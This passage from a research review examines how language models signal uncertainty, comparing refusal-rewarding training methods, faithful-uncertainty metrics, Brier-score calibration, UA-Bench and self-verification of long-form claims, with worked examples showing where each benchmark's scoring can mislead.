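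CalibraRL rewards a refusal more when the model's other attempts at the same question are mostly wrong, and penalizes a wrong answer more when its token probabilities are high. Zhang and colleagues compare it with TruthRL, an earlier method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. All the models answer from retrieved documents. The shares below are calculated from the published scores.

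| Model and questions | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Google queries | TruthRL | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| | CalibraRL | 27% | 12% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | TruthRL | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| | CalibraRL | 63% | 15% | 21% |

On the Google queries, Llama-3-8B lost about one right answer for every error it avoided, so its net score stayed the same. On trivia, Qwen2.5-7B made fewer errors and gave more right answers while declining the same share of questions. This improvement may come from reading the documents better rather than choosing better when to decline. To find out, a researcher could have both versions of the model answer every question and compare their accuracy.

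## When known and unknown are too coarse

UNCLE's any-of-five rule labels a fact known even if the model gets it wrong in four of five tries. Suppose a model names the production designer of *V for Vendetta* correctly only once in five tries, and then writes "I think it was Owen Paterson, but I'm not sure." The benchmark counts this as over-hedging, and KCR, UA and EA all fall. But the doubt is appropriate, because a reader who trusted the model's flat statements about such facts would usually be misled. This is the main objection to sorting facts into only two groups.

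Yang and colleagues suggest improving their probe by sampling more answers, varying the threshold to pick out "Maybe Known" facts, or looking for signs of knowledge in the model's internal activity.

More samples alone would make the problem worse. A fact that the model gets right 5% of the time would be labeled known 23% of the time with five samples and 64% of the time with twenty. More samples help only if the researcher counts how many answers are right, rather than checking whether any are.

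A "maybe known" grade answers the objection more directly, because a benchmark could then reward a hedged guess on a half-known fact. Yang and colleagues don't describe how they would score it. With only five tries, chance would also affect which facts get the grade. If it covered one to four right answers, a fact that the model gets right 90% of the time would get this grade 41% of the time.

### Matching the hedge to the consistency

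A different approach drops the grades altogether. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, propose that the strength of a hedge should match how consistently the model gives the answer. They call this faithful uncertainty and measure it as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and a second language model acts as judge and picks out the claim.
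2. The judge estimates the claim's *decisiveness*, which is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone.
3. The model answers the same question 20 more times. Its *confidence* in the claim is 1 minus the share of these answers that contradict it.
4. The faithfulness of the answer is 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|. If the answer contains several claims, the differences are averaged.

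An unhedged claim that the model often contradicts lowers the score, and so does a hedged claim that it always repeats. The scoring doesn't use the correct answer at any step.

A plain average of these scores would favor models that are usually consistent, since a model that never hedges would get a score equal to its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore group the answers by confidence and give each level equal weight, so that a model that never hedges scores 0.5.

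The study tested five models from OpenAI and Google on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When they were told to hedge if unsure, the best score was 0.70, but even in that case decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets and again found low faithfulness. Prompts that told a model to reflect on its own confidence raised faithfulness by up to 61%, while methods that fit confidence to accuracy could lower it. The paper also compared its judge's scores with human ratings. For hedged short answers, the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 scoring method. This makes the 2024 scores for hedged answers less reliable, but it doesn't affect the finding that models didn't hedge at all.

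Newer models do little better. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, gave three frontier models the MetaFaith prompts and trained four small open models. The table below includes the two largest of the four. In training, a model attached a confidence score to each sentence and received more reward the closer the score was to its measured consistency. Good answers counted for more if the model had also correctly predicted how faithful its scores would be. The last row of the table is not from the paper.

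| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 0.83 | 57% |
| Any model that calls every answer a coin flip | 0.75 | any |

The coin-flip row shows that 0.5 is too low a baseline. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a decisiveness of 0.5 on every answer is off by 0.25 on average, which gives a score of 0.75. This constant hedge doesn't help the reader decide which answers to trust, yet it scores higher than all three frontier models. If a model's confidence covers a narrower range, the best constant hedge scores higher still. Only the trained models score above 0.75. Their figures are for numerical scores. A separate Google model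 then turned those scores into hedges, with nearly the same results. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the reward for self-prediction, had already brought Llama to 0.77, but it left Qwen at 0.51.

A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" only when it is nearly sure. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this by calculating a model's average confidence when it uses each phrase. For GPT-5, these averages predicted its confidence in new answers to within 0.11 on the same kind of task but only to within 0.26 on other tasks. Much of the consistency with which most models seemed to rank the phrases across tasks came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like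 these, recording only whether an answer contains a hedge loses little information. UNCLE's coarseness matters more in its labels for what the model knows.

Confidence is also hard to measure when a model reasons at length before answering. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimated it in three ways for each step of the same reasoning. On a set of very hard questions, the average confidence of the model QwQ-32B was 0.82 by its internal activity, 0.70 by resampling and 0.61 by token probabilities. A smaller DeepSeek model was more faithful than QwQ-32B by two methods but less faithful by resampling.

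### One half-known fact under three rules

Suppose a model names Owen Paterson as the production designer in two of five tries and gives a different wrong name in each of the other three. Its confidence in "Owen Paterson" is then 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. Suppose also that a reader would assign a probability of 1 to a flat statement and 0.5 to the hedged version ("I think it was Owen Paterson, but I'm not sure"). The net score, as on AA-Omniscience, adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong one.

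| Reply | Two-way split | Net score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen Paterson, stated flatly | Credit | +1 | 0.4 |
| Owen Paterson, with the hedge | Fault (over-hedging) | 0 | 0.9 |
| "I don't know" | Fault (over-hedging) | 0 | Not scored |

Because this flat answer happened to be right, it does best under the two-way split and the net score, though it does worst under faithful uncertainty. If the model answers flatly every time and its true success rate is 40%, it earns credit under the split 40% of the time, while hedging never earns any. Its average net score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so over many such facts, hedging or abstaining gets a higher net score. Average faithfulness is 0.28 for flat answers and 0.78 for hedged ones, because each wrong name has a confidence of only 0.2.

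How the known/unknown split scores an answer also depends on the probe. Under the all-of-ten rule that Cheng and colleagues used, this fact would almost certainly count as unknown, so the hedge would get credit instead of the unhedged correct answer. Faithful uncertainty avoids such reversals because it has no threshold.

Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score also has a gap, because it leaves out abstentions. This mattered little in their tests, where the models declined 1% of the questions with the ordinary prompt and 10% with the instruction to hedge. But a very cautious model that answered only when its confidence was above 0.9, and then without hedging, would have an average faithfulness of at least 0.9 no matter how many answers it withheld. UNCLE's known row would show this over-hedging.

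### Consistently wrong

The two-way split has a bigger advantage when a model always gives the same wrong answer. Suppose it names the same wrong designer in all five tries and then states that name without hedging. Decisiveness and confidence are both 1, so the answer is perfectly faithful. If the model hedged, its faithfulness would fall to 0.5. UNCLE would label the fact unknown, count the unhedged answer as a confident error and give credit for the hedge, which is the useful result for the reader.

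Such errors are common. Between a third and two thirds of the errors remained when Kalai and colleagues withheld answers that a model didn't repeat.

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" but still count them as hallucinations, and reply that only more knowledge can fix them. They argue that a model can't report an error it has no way of detecting, but can in principle report how sure it is, because that information is inside the model. On this view, developers should keep adding knowledge and also teach models to express whatever uncertainty remains. They compare this to trusting a doctor who isn't always right but who separates a firm diagnosis from a guess.

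This is a reasonable account of what training can achieve, but it doesn't make faithfulness a sufficient test. A model can easily give consistent answers without knowing the right one. At temperature 0 a model repeats nearly every answer, so nearly every unhedged answer sampled at that setting would look faithful. Yona and colleagues note that the training that turns a base model into an assistant tends to make its answers less varied and the model overconfident. If training led a model to settle on one of its wrong guesses, a faithfulness test would reclassify a poorly hedged error as an honest mistake, although the model had learned nothing. A test based on right answers would still count it as a confident error.

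Researchers can measure degrees of doubt and check them against the correct answers. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues asked 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. If a model is right about the half-known designer 40% of the time, it averages 0.24 by stating 40% each time and 0.60 by stating 100%. Repeating a falsehood with full confidence scores 1, the worst possible result.

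Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, whereas a constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore added more information than Gemini's, though this comparison relies on only one person.

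### Flawed questions and the model's own limits

All these measures treat doubt as a single quantity, but a model can be unsure for different reasons. Every question in UNCLE is supposed to have a definite answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a set of over 3,500 questions from six datasets that also includes questions without a definite answer. A model has to give an answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question has no single answer, or reply "Model Uncertain" if it has one that the model can't work out. The distinction matters because the user should clarify the question in the first case and look up the answer in the second.

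The researchers know in advance which questions lack a single answer. They identify a model's limits afterwards, by treating every answerable question it didn't get right as one it should have labeled "Model Uncertain". With this shortcut, which AA-Omniscience also uses, a half-known fact counts as a limit whenever the model happens to miss it.

Ren and colleagues tested 18 models and reported an F1 score for each kind of doubt, weighting the two groups of questions equally. The last row here is calculated from their formulas.

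| Model | Questions | Accuracy | F1, "Data Uncertain" | F1, "Model Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Knowledge | 10.4% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Knowledge | 32.3% | 72.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extended reasoning | Knowledge | 5.4% | 69.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, no extended reasoning | Mathematics | 78.9% | 70.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | Mathematics | 80.0% | 68.1% | 0.0% |
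| Always replies "Data Uncertain" | Either | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models recognize flawed questions fairly well but not their own limits. The last row casts doubt on the first claim, because a model that called every question flawed would score 66.7%, only a few points below most of the models shown. The weakness at recognizing their own limits is much clearer. On mathematics, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B never correctly attributed a failure to its own limits, although it sometimes did on knowledge questions, where its F1 was 40.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads models to assume a solution must exist and to call the question flawed when they can't find one.

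The high scores on mathematics are also hard to interpret, because the answerable problems come from olympiads while the unanswerable ones are easier standard problems with information removed. A model could do well by labeling hard-looking problems as too hard for it and easy-looking ones as incomplete, even if it couldn't judge its own ability. A fairer test would remove information from some of the olympiad problems.

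### How much "very likely" is worth

Grading hedges by strength requires a numerical value for each phrase, and people and models may use the same phrase differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the values people give to 115 phrases from psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted models to use such phrases and fitted a new value to each one to best predict whether the model's answers were right. To make the values of rare phrases more stable, they pulled the values of similarly spelled phrases closer together.

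These are some of the values for GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

| Phrase | Human value | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The 11 fitted values that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o are probably not its chances of being right. If they were, GPT-4o would never have been right when it wrote "likely", which is hard to believe. All 11 are also, after rounding, whole multiples of 1/31, which is what would result from rounding a narrower set of values and stretching it to run from 0 to 1. The gap between the model's 0.355 for "very likely" and the human value of 0.853 therefore doesn't measure how far the model departs from human usage.

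The order of the phrases is more informative, because stretching doesn't change it. People rate "very likely" well above "I think", but the fitted values reverse that order. The fitted values also predicted errors better. On a set of school mathematics problems, they raised the AUROC for GPT-4o's answers to about 0.6, from 0.41 with the human values, which is worse than chance. Values fitted to one model worked moderately well for others on the science questions, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72, so models seem to use the phrases in partly similar ways.

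A developer could use such a table to decide which answers to check. Readers have no such table and will take "very likely" in the ordinary sense. For them, the right standard is the values people assign to these phrases, and a model that departs from those values is misleading even if it is consistent.

### Models that judge their own claims

A researcher can ask the model to check what it has written instead of interpreting hedges or sampling repeated answers. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's long answers into single claims, checks whether each is supported, and asks the same model whether the claim is correct. The *self-known* score is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct. The *self-unknown* score is the share of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect. If a model accepts 63 of 70 supported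 claims and rejects 12 of 30 unsupported ones, its self-known score is 90% and its self-unknown score is 40%.

The two scores have to be read together, because a model that rejected everything would have a self-unknown score of 100% and a self-known score of zero. They also measure something different from UNCLE's rates. Accepting a claim on review doesn't show that the model could have produced it in answer to a question, since recognizing an answer is often easier than recalling it. A model can also write a claim without hedging and then reject it on review.

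Tu and colleagues found this in models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Self-unknown scores were well above zero, so the models rejected some of their own false statements when asked. Even the advanced models also rejected some of their own true statements. Questioning the models therefore revealed some doubt that their text had not expressed, but acting on that doubt would also discard some correct information.

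Models with higher self-known scores were more factual, as expected, but those with higher self-unknown scores were less factual. This may be because a weak model makes many errors that it can spot on review, while a stronger model would repeat most of its remaining errors. A high self-unknown score would then partly reflect careless writing. Tu and colleagues also found that unsupported claims became more common later in a text, and that their number could grow without much change in either score. Length itself seems to cause some errors, which a short question about the same fact wouldn't reveal.
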